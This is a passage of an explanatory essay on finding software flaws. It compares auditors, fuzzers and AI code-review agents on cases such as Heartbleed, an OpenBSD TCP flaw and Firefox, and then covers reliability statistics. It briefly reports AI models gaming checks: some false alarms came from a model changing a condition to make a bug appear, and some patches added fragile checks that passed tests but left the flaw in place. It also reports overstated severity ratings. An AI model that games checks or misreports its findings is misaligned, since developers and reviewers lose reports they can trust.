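Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, allows a more direct comparison because an auditor and a fuzzer found it within two weeks of each other. It closely resembles the invented parser's second flaw. To check that a connection is still alive, one computer sends a short message called a heartbeat, along with its length, and the other sends back a copy. OpenSSL did not check the length. If the stated length was greater than the actual length, OpenSSL filled the rest of the reply with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include the server's private keys.

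*The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014) recounts that a German graduate student made the mistake in 2011 and a British consultant approved the change. The flaw first appeared in OpenSSL 1.0.1, released in March 2012.

Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed around 21 March 2014 while reading OpenSSL's code line by line. *The Fuzzing Files*, by ForAllSecure, quotes an interview in which he said he looked mainly because people had recently found other encryption bugs, including goto fail. He suspected that similar libraries contained more flaws. Choosing what to read is therefore part of an auditor's skill.

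About 12 days later, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same flaw with a fuzzer for network protocols. They were working on a new feature to recognise unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability. In Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug*, Antti Karjalainen recalls noticing that one reply was "unusually large". The server had not crashed, but the engineers knew a reply should be an exact copy of the message.

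When the second report arrived, OpenSSL's developers already suspected that someone had leaked the flaw. They decided waiting was too risky and published it within about three hours. Sovanto (2014), who helped coordinate the disclosure, maintains that the second discovery was independent. The auditor found the flaw first, but it had gone undiscovered for two years, so a 12-day lead is too small to show that either method is better.

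Other tools had missed Heartbleed. Ordinary fuzzers had no way to recognize it, because out-of-bounds reads like Heartbleed's rarely cause a crash. Most of the static analysis tools that Wheeler investigated could not have found it in their normal configuration, because OpenSSL's code was too convoluted for them. The one exception he knew of, a free tool called CQual++, was hard to run and interpret, and his evidence that it could find the flaw is an anonymous report from after the flaw became public. Full code coverage would not have helped either, because the flaw was a missing check and coverage tools only measure which existing code runs.

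A year later, in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Boeck (2015) tested whether AFL could have found the flaw. AFL could supply input only through files, but OpenSSL receives heartbeats over a network. Boeck therefore wrote a program in which two copies of OpenSSL connect to each other, saved their messages as files, and let AFL replace the first message. The seed was an ordinary opening message, so AFL had to turn it into a heartbeat. After about six hours, AddressSanitizer stopped the program as it tried to read 32,768 bytes from a block of 17,736.

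Boeck tried not to use what he knew about the flaw, but he did know that one existed. He also points out that hardly anyone knew of AFL in early 2014, and that he had failed to get an early version of it to work with AddressSanitizer. Zalewski (2015), who wrote AFL, wondered whether Boeck's set-up had been too counterintuitive for people to try. Arnold (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, replied that Boeck's trick was clever but would work only for the opening messages of a few protocols.

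Fuzzers can therefore find Heartbleed too. A suitable oracle, AddressSanitizer, was available for almost the whole time the flaw existed, from 2012 onwards. But somebody still had to connect it to a fuzzer and write the harness.

### Turning rules into checks

AddressSanitizer works on any C program because no C program should read outside a buffer. The tester can write checks for rules that apply to only one program. Testing with a check that must be true for every input is called property-based testing.

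Meumertzheim's example is JsonSanitizer, a library that makes data safe to put inside a script on a web page. If the data contained the tag that ends a script, an attacker could follow it with a script of their own. The whole check takes two lines:

```
output = sanitize(input)
assert output does not contain "</script>"
```

A fuzzer with this check found a vulnerability (CVE-2021-23899) that would not have caused a crash. The tester needed to know what the library was for, but not how it worked.

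A tester who doesn't know the right output may still know how the outputs for related inputs should compare. Checking such a relation is called metamorphic testing. OpenSSL once squared some very large numbers incorrectly because of a bug. Nobody can look up the square of a random 500-digit number, but the Fuzzing Project suggests checking that the result equals the number multiplied by itself. Compiler tests that delete unexecuted code from a program use the same idea, since the program's output should stay the same.

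A metamorphic check could also catch the faulty permission check in the invented parser. Suppose each record has exactly one owner. The tester sends the same delete message once as Alice and once as Bob, restoring the same database before each attempt. If both deletions succeed, at least one was wrong. The tester doesn't have to specify who owns which record, and the same check works for every command that only an owner may use. The check fails if the rule has exceptions, such as administrators who may delete anything, so somebody still has to know the rules.

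A good check can detect a flaw even when it causes no harm during the test. Adams and colleagues describe Bochspwn, a project that looked for race conditions in the Windows kernel. If the kernel reads a value from a program's memory, checks it, and then reads it again, another thread may have changed the value in between. The researchers recorded each time the kernel read a program's memory and searched for cases where it read the same location more than once. Their test did not need a change to occur in the brief interval between reads, which an ordinary fuzzer would rarely hit.

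These checks make human understanding more useful, because an auditor who finds one repeated read can turn the observation into a check that can find other bugs like it, including in code written later. Checks can't replace the auditor when nobody yet knows what rule to check, as was the case with Spectre.

### What careful readers miss

Fuzzers also find flaws that people missed when reading the code. Heartbleed was one such flaw, and it went unnoticed for two years. Security researcher Kaminsky (2014) complained that noticing it should not have taken heroism, since the change plainly contained a length field. It was missed partly because few people were reading the code. According to Schneier, thousands of large companies used OpenSSL, but none took the time to review the code after its release. The consultant who approved the change did read it but missed the mistake.

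People also easily overlook flaws in how a program handles nonsensical input, because they tend to follow what the code is meant to do. Java prevents most memory errors, but by April 2022 the fuzzer Jazzer had found more than 500 bugs in 23 Java projects on OSS-Fuzz, including more than 50 that affected security. Problems that fuzzers typically find in Java programs include unhandled errors and inputs that make the program loop forever or run out of memory. To rule these out by reading, an auditor would have to consider every strange value at every step, a tedious task that a fuzzer can do easily.

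Experts can also misunderstand code they have studied. After Heartbleed, James Kupsch and Barton Miller, the inventor of fuzzing, examined how OpenSSL manages memory. They concluded that it splits large blocks into smaller ones itself, which would have hidden the flaw from tools like AddressSanitizer. Wheeler repeated this in early versions of his essay and wrote that fuzzing would probably have failed on unmodified OpenSSL. He and another researcher later reread the code and found that it did not split the blocks, and Kupsch and Miller corrected their paper. Boeck had also switched off OpenSSL's memory management in case it hid the flaw, but when he then ran AFL on the default version, it found Heartbleed there too.

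## What changed when language models began to read code?

Few people can audit code well, so most code is never read carefully. Language models can now do some of this reading, on any project and as often as someone pays to run them.

In an early success in 2024, BigSleep, an AI system from Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams, found an exploitable memory error in the database library SQLite. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*, Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed. In other early attempts, described in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers asked models such as GPT-4 to look for flaws in risky parts of Firefox's code, but got too many false alarms for the method to be practical. Mozilla attributes the later improvement to better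 models and to software that lets a model run the program and test suspected flaws.

### How agentic code review works

In agentic code review, a language model reads code, forms hypotheses about flaws and runs the program to test them. Carlini and colleagues used the following procedure with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the slice-counter flaw in FFmpeg:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access.
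2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, while a file that parses data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-ranked ones. The prompt is one paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads code until it suspects a flaw.
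5. It runs the program to test the suspicion, adding debugging code if necessary, and repeats steps 4 and 5 as often as it needs to.
6. It reports either that it found no bug, or a bug together with an input that demonstrates it.
7. A final copy reads each report and filters out bugs that are real but unimportant.

In the invented parser, `length` can be as high as 255, but the buffer holds only 64 bytes. A model would identify this mismatch from the code, write one message with a length of 200, and run the parser with AddressSanitizer to check for the overflow. A fuzzer would trigger the same overflow without using the buffer's size, but it would need many more runs.

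The sanitizer matters as much here as in fuzzing, because a model can describe a flaw convincingly when there is none. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 memory errors that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and all were real. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla's Brian Grinstead explains that the system makes the model keep working until AddressSanitizer reports an error. Mozilla had seen fewer than 15 false alarms, most of them caused by the model changing a condition to make the bug appear, such as switching on a setting meant for testing. Anthropic concentrated its earlier searches on memory errors because they are easy to confirm, so those searches are weak evidence about logic flaws.

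### Two mistakes in OpenBSD

When Mythos Preview was announced, the oldest flaw it had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The developers have since fixed it.

TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections, numbers every byte so that the receiver can acknowledge what has arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes that the receiver has not acknowledged although later ones have arrived. In Carlini and colleagues' example, the sender has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so the list contains one hole, 11 to 14. OpenBSD deletes any hole that a new acknowledgement fills. If the acknowledgement starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, OpenBSD also adds a hole to the end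 of the list.

The code contained two mistakes. First, it checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. This is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. Second, if one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the code tried to attach the new hole to the deleted one. This crashes the machine. It looks impossible for one acknowledgement to do both, because it would have to start at or before byte 11 and also after byte 20.

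It is possible because the numbers wrap around. TCP's byte numbers have 32 bits and return to 0 after about 4.3 billion. To decide whether *a* comes before *b*, OpenBSD calculated *a* − *b* as a signed number and checked whether it was negative. This works only if the two numbers are fairly close together. The problem is easier to see with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, and whose signed versions run from −128 to 127. Suppose an acknowledgement claims to start at byte 147:

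- 147 − 11 = 136, which is too large for a signed number and wraps around to 136 − 256 = −120. So 147 seems to come before 11.
- 20 − 147 = −127. So 20 seems to come before 147.

The acknowledgement therefore passes both tests and crashes the machine. A check on the start of the range would have rejected such a distant number. An auditor who noticed only one of the two mistakes could reasonably have dismissed it as harmless.

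A fuzzer would have had little chance of finding the flaw by luck. In the 8-bit example, only the ten starts from 139 to 148 pass both tests. With 32-bit numbers and the same hole, only ten starts out of 4.3 billion would pass. Ordinary traffic passes each test separately, so coverage feedback would hardly guide a fuzzer towards a number that passes both. A solver could easily calculate such a number, but someone would first have had to set it up for this code with a suitable list of holes.

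Carlini and colleagues ran the procedure about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, and those runs produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The FFmpeg work took several hundred runs and about $10,000. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars.

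### Firefox

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, including some that people and other tools had found.

Mozilla published a small sample of the reports. In one, a web page contains a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflows a 16-bit number much as FFmpeg's slices did. Fuzzers had missed this flaw for years, although the test page is very short. In another, Firefox's privileged main process would decode any wallpaper image it received from a less trusted process, even if an attacker had taken over that process. This does no harm unless the image decoder also has a flaw, so there was no crash for a fuzzer to detect. The model had to work out which inputs the main process should trust.

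Outside researchers had sometimes escaped from Firefox's restricted processes by tampering with prototypes, objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla froze the prototypes in the main process. Mozilla later found in its logs that the model had tried this method many times and failed each time.

Mozilla has found no category of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't. It has also seen no bug from the model that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The first claim is hard to check because nobody has a list of the flaws the model missed.

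The 271 fixes are strong evidence that years of fuzzing and expert review had left many flaws in Firefox, but weaker evidence that models find flaws faster than fuzzers. Developers had already fixed most of the flaws that fuzzers could easily find, while the model was reading much of the code for the first time. OSS-Fuzz also found bugs at a high rate when it started on a new project. A fairer comparison would run both methods on new code as developers write it.

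### BigSleep and Fuzzilli on the same code

Google tests V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with both Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that mutates programs in an intermediate language, and BigSleep, which uses a language model to review code. Groß (2026) compared the two in *Fuzzers vs. AI*. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change to V8 within a few hours. BigSleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test program for each bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a service that sorts crashes and files reports.

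| Reports from April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

The leading tool, or the size of its lead, changes from row to row. BigSleep leads in the first row, but its total includes many configuration problems with little effect on security, such as an unfinished mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Fuzzilli leads in the second row partly because of duplicate reports, which ClusterFuzz can miss when the chains of function calls differ. In May, ClusterFuzz filed one of Fuzzilli's reports and closed it the same day, probably because the fix for another report had stopped the crash.

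For the last row, Groß counted only reports that had led to at least one fix and that developers had not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. About 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities and 47% of BigSleep's met these conditions. Groß calls the result roughly a tie, and a difference of eight could easily be due to chance.

The overlap matters more to a team deciding whether to run both tools. Comparing the actual reports gave an overlap of 25%, but Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate it. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug that one tool reports before the other tool finds it. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to estimate how many both tools could have found. These gave an overlap of roughly 60%.

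If overlap means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both Fuzzilli and BigSleep found, 25% is about 16 vulnerabilities in those six months, and 60% is about 31. Google would then have missed between 6 and 21 vulnerabilities without Fuzzilli, and between 14 and 29 without BigSleep. Groß recommends using both.

The comparison covers only one program. Fuzzilli is designed specifically for JavaScript engines, so a general-purpose fuzzer would probably have done worse. Groß also gives no cost per bug, because Google has not tuned either system to minimise it.

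### Twenty-one logic bugs

BigSleep and Fuzzilli mostly report bugs that a crash can confirm. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines logic bugs, which rarely cause crashes. It defines them as behaviour that conflicts with a program's invariants, the implicit rules for how it should work.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes the experiment, which used 21 known logic bugs from 2016 to 2026: nine in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression programs zstd and Brotli. The model, Claude Mythos 5, received the unfixed code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if one of these inputs gave different results in the fixed and unfixed versions. This is differential testing, but the model couldn't use it as an oracle because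 scoring took place after the run.

The researchers tried four methods, three times per bug. In one of them, the model wrote informal correctness proofs, which are arguments in ordinary language that the code always obeys a rule, called an invariant. A gap in the argument may indicate a bug. In the blind version of the test, the model had to work out the invariant from the code, while in the informed version the researchers supplied it.

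| Method | Found blind | Found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 13 by reading, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 | 1 |

Agentic code review found nearly twice as many bugs when the researchers supplied the invariant, so working out the invariant was evidently the hard part. Fuzzing's low score is surprising, because a tester who knows the invariant can turn it into an assertion. The bugs may have needed inputs that a fuzzer rarely produces, or the model may have set up the fuzzing badly.

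A model could also score well by remembering the bugs, so the researchers asked each of nine models about them without showing any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none, and Sonnet 5 recalled three but claimed to remember invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed later.

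Models recognised some of the bugs they were tested on, which weakens the evidence that newer models reason better. In blind code review of 21 bugs, Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, the scores were 0, 1 and 5, so Mythos 5.2 found 10 of the other 12. Memory may explain part of the gap between its results on the two groups, but the nine may also be harder, since Opus 4.5 found four of the other 12 although it recalled none of them. The rise from 0 to 5 suggests that the models improved at finding bugs, though nine bugs are a small sample.

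The runs also found 316 other bugs in these old versions, although a language model checked them. Developers had already fixed or knew of 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

In one search of current software, code review revealed that Caliptra, a component that checks whether a chip's software is genuine, could be made to run unverified firmware during an update. Like Apple's "goto fail", this flaw let a program accept something it should reject. In another search, informal proofs revealed more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether small programs can safely run inside the kernel.

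### Fourteen thousand findings without names

NOVA, a system from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, only 85 matched anything already public. Memory and calculation errors made up 4% of the findings, or 8% when flaws that exhaust a program's resources are included. Most of the rest were flaws that leave the program running normally, such as missing permission checks.

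The 8% share of vulnerabilities that fuzzers can find depends on the languages of the projects, so it can't be generalized to all software. In C and C++, NOVA's findings were concentrated in memory errors, while in PHP, Java and Python most were permission flaws like the one in the invented parser.

Outsiders cannot check the total because Unit 42 has not named any affected projects or published any CVE numbers. The number of separate mistakes behind the findings is also unclear. NOVA reported 1,280 flaws in shared packages and another 4,141 cases in which an application's code reached a vulnerable package. Fixing one package could remove several of those cases.

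### How reliable are the counts?

Anthropic's own totals have a similar problem. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Help Net Security reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. The reviewed candidates were probably better than average, since Carlini and colleagues say they sent the most severe bugs for review first. Developers had released only 97 fixes by that date.

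The evidence conflicts on how accurately the model rates severity. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But of the 27 flaws that later had both a published advisory and a CVE number, the model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated that of one. It had rated eight as critical, and only one of those ratings was confirmed. For Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' work. The developers rated the flaw as low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The earlier reviewers may have agreed with the model because they relied on the same source code, which doesn't show how people install and use a program. Twenty-seven flaws are too few to establish an error rate.

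The model did poorly on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports that curl's developers accepted only one of its five "confirmed vulnerabilities", with the lowest severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. But other AI tools had already helped remove two or three hundred bugs from curl, and Stenberg considers such tools much better than traditional static analysis. The model's poor result on curl therefore gives little reason to doubt the use of AI to find bugs.

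Public records offer a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's counts. The research group Epoch AI found that high and critical CVE entries from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Some of the increase may come from other models or from people looking harder, but it would be difficult to explain if most of the new findings weren't real.

### Comprehension, search or both?

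Agentic code review is organised as a search. Someone starts hundreds of runs without knowing which will succeed. Many find nothing important, and a sanitizer confirms the successes. The "Bitter Lesson" argument applies in the sense that more money buys more runs and probably more bugs.

A language model that reads code can find a flaw in far fewer attempts than fuzzing, which can take trillions. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw within about a thousand runs, although only a tiny share of possible input values would trigger it. Even if each run had tried thousands of inputs, the model would have been unlikely to find the flaw by luck, so most of the information must have come from the code.

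The blind logic-bug test is better evidence of comprehension, because the model had to infer how the program should behave and then find an input that made it behave otherwise. The researchers assumed that a successful input reflected correct reasoning, without checking this separately. Some inputs could have exposed a bug by accident, but probably few did, because fuzzing found none of the 21 bugs in the blind test.

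Repairing a flaw is another test of whether someone understands it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. Few of the patches worked completely. The models often blocked only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. People make the same mistake, as Microsoft did with Zerologon. A model can apparently understand a flaw well enough to trigger it but not well enough to remove it, though the study covers only six difficult cases.

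Some newer systems use a language model to interpret code and a conventional tool to search for flaws. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a model infer from Python code and its documentation what each function should do, and write these properties as tests. Random testing then looked for inputs that violated them. CODE-AUGUR, described in Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, uses a model to add invariants to the program as assertions. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate them, with feedback when an input comes closer to doing so, which ordinary coverage doesn't provide. On two benchmarks, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than other AI systems, including ATLANTIS, which had won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated flaw finding and repair that ended in 2025.

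In the hypothetical parser example, such a system might infer that only a record's owner may delete it, and add the assertion the developer forgot. But if the rule has exceptions the model missed, the fuzzer will report correct behaviour as a bug. Someone who knows what the server is for then has to decide whether to change the program or the rule.

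## What can testing rule out?

When fuzzers, auditors and language models stop finding bugs in a program, its developers still can't be sure that none are left. In 1970, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that people can use testing to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their absence".

Dijkstra's claim that testing can't show the absence of bugs is slightly too strong. He discussed exceptions in the same essay, according to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function accepts only a limited number of inputs, a tester can try them all. If it accepts infinitely many, tests can still show whether it works for a limited range, such as every date within 10,000 years of today. That is about 7.3 million dates, which would take about four hours at 500 tests a second.

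Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as inputs grow. A function that takes one 32-bit number has 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that tests a million a second needs a little over an hour. With two such numbers, the same computer needs about 585,000 years. The tester also needs a way to tell whether each output is correct, and the result must not depend on anything besides the inputs, such as timing or earlier calls.

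Understanding the code can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In the invented parser, the copy depends only on the length byte and on how many bytes of text follow, not on what those bytes are. Text beyond 255 bytes makes no difference, because the parser never copies more than that. If a developer repairs the copy without changing these properties, they can test all 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations with a sanitizer in about two minutes. If all the tests pass, the copy never leaves its memory blocks for any message. The developer has to read the code to know that these tests are enough.

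Symbolic execution can support similar claims, because a solver checks all the inputs that follow a path at once. If a tool like KLEE follows every path for messages of up to 100 bytes and finds no error, then no message within that limit causes an error that the tool can recognise, though a longer one might. A proof like CompCert's has no size limit, but covers only what somebody has formalised.

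### Running every branch

Since testers can rarely try every input, many try to run every line or branch instead. Three messages are enough to do this for the invented parser: a message with some other command, a correct delete request from someone who hasn't logged in, and a correct delete request from the record's owner. Together they take both directions at both branches, so coverage is 100%. But the parser handles all three messages properly, so the tests reveal none of its three flaws.

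The same is true of a real program, the database library SQLite. It is known for its thorough testing, yet BigSleep found an exploitable memory error in it in 2024, and nine of the 21 logic bugs in Anthropic's experiment came from it. High coverage is still worth having, because a line that no test has run could do anything. A coverage report would have exposed Apple's "goto fail", but it can't show that the lines work with values the tests didn't use.

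### The 3/N bound

Tests on a random sample of inputs can support a weaker claim, that the program rarely fails. Suppose that each test fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the tests are independent. The chance that *N* tests all pass is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ *e*^(−*pN*)

The chance of a clean result falls as *p* rises, and reaches 5% when *e*^(−*pN*) = 0.05, or *pN* = ln 20 ≈ 3. So after *N* clean tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*N*, because a program with a higher failure rate would have failed at least one of the tests more than 95% of the time. The probability that the program is this reliable may not be 95%, since it also depends on how reliable the program was likely to be before testing.

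To show that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester therefore needs 3 million clean tests. A million would be too few, because a program that fails exactly once in a million uses has a 37% chance of passing them all. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

Fixing the bug doesn't restore the earlier count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can do any amount of damage. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time again.

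The bound applies to anything testers can sample, including the rare outputs of language models, but only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini mention that testers have met this condition in realistic industrial settings. Even then, the bound holds only for the kind of use tested, since the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

This assumption fails against an attacker, who chooses the input and needs only one that causes a failure. Suppose the parser's developers replay 3 million messages recorded from ordinary users without a failure. They can conclude that ordinary users will rarely trigger one. But an attacker who knows about the overflow can send a message with a length of 200, which makes the parser fail every time.

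More tests don't solve this. Running ten trillion independent inputs a day for ten years without a failure would put the failure probability below about one in 10¹⁶ per input. By the generous estimate given earlier, a fuzzer's chance of hitting the libwebp flaw was about one in 10³⁰ per input, yet attackers were exploiting it. A fuzzer's inputs also aren't a sample of real use, so ordinary users can't infer from its clean runs how often the program will fail.

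### A billion hours

Some software has to be far more reliable than one failure in a million uses. The most frequently quoted requirement is that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini don't find this excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The rule exempts software faults, and they consider that exemption unreasonable where engineers otherwise quantify risk.

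To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours on average, a tester would need to run it for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at the same time.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their requirement was ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure still takes an average of 114 years to appear.

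Testing faster than real time helps if the system normally sits idle between inputs. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years shrink to 16 months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so there is no idle time to skip.

A more realistic test might last 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a tester can conclude if the program doesn't fail in that time and the tester had no idea beforehand how reliable it was. The chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

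1,000 / (1,000 + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a 1% chance of failing within the next ten. For the tester to expect an even chance of a billion more hours, the program must already have run for a billion. Someone with good reasons to trust the program from the start could be more optimistic, but most of the confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test.

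Testers also can't establish very high reliability by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating the improvement. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later fixes remove rarer bugs and improve the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

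Butler and Finelli applied this kind of extrapolation to six experimental programs and assumed that it would hold all the way to their target. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach that target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

### Other kinds of evidence

Some software is very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were from years of use on many copies, but the makers of a new aircraft need to know that its software is reliable before it carries passengers, so they might combine testing with other evidence.

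The developers' record could add to the evidence from testing. If a development method has produced a good enough system in all *n* attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes the chance is 11/12, so there is still about an 8% chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think a good record followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than the test alone, but not dramatically more.

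Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would have about a one in 100 million chance of failing during an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1%. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The failures were probably related because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

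Testers also can't easily check whether versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably produce no joint failure. The developers might conclude that the versions are independent and expect a joint failure only once in several billion hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found that it mostly still held. Cheaper computers let engineers simulate far more tests, but doubts about the harness and the oracle then mattered more. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the oracle can't recognise the dangerous failure, no number of clean tests can reduce that chance, because such an oracle would report a clean result whether or not the failure occurred.

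Littlewood and Strigini became more interested in the probability that a program has no faults at all. A proof or a very simple design is evidence of this, but it is little help in estimating how often a faulty program fails. The probability is useful when a safety system has two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Suppose tests show that a complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that a much simpler channel contains any fault. If the simple channel has no faults, the system can't fail through a software fault. If it has one, the system fails no more often than the complex channel. The chance of failure on a demand is therefore at most 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. This calculation doesn't assume that two faulty programs fail independently, but it does assume that a fault in the simple channel doesn't make the complex one likely to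 be worse than the tests suggest. The 1% figure also needs evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that hardly anyone records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Engineers can also design the surrounding system to depend less on any one program. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, the guidelines for British nuclear plants did not let anyone assume a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the 3/*N* rule, 30,000 realistic tests without a failure could support that figure. But the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor needed a failure rate below one in 10 million demands, and the one for a later British design needed a rate below one in a billion.

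The aviation standard DO-178B gives guidance on good practice but sets no numerical target for software errors, because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimating them. IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends statistical testing but says it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Some people have used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend standards without numerical targets. Both reject this use of it, because following good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system. They also say they did not set a universal limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford.

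### Fuzzing as species discovery

When a fuzzer has found no crash after a week, its user has to decide whether to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecologists, who can never catch every insect in a rainforest but can estimate how many species they have missed. An input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program corresponds to its species. An input that crashes counts as a different species from one that takes the same path without crashing.

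The method relies on the species that have turned up exactly once. Suppose each input follows path *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The next input discovers that path if the first *n* inputs all missed it and the next one hits it. Adding this up over all paths gives the chance of discovering something new:

*U* = sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*

A path has turned up exactly once if one of the *n* inputs hit it and all the others missed. The expected number of such paths, divided by *n*, is

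sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1)

The two sums are almost equal when *n* is large, so the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, is a good estimate of *U*. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate, and a fuzzer can calculate it without knowing any of the probabilities.

Böhme ran AFL on djpeg, the JPEG decoder from Zalewski's experiment, with AddressSanitizer switched on. It found no crashes.

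| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
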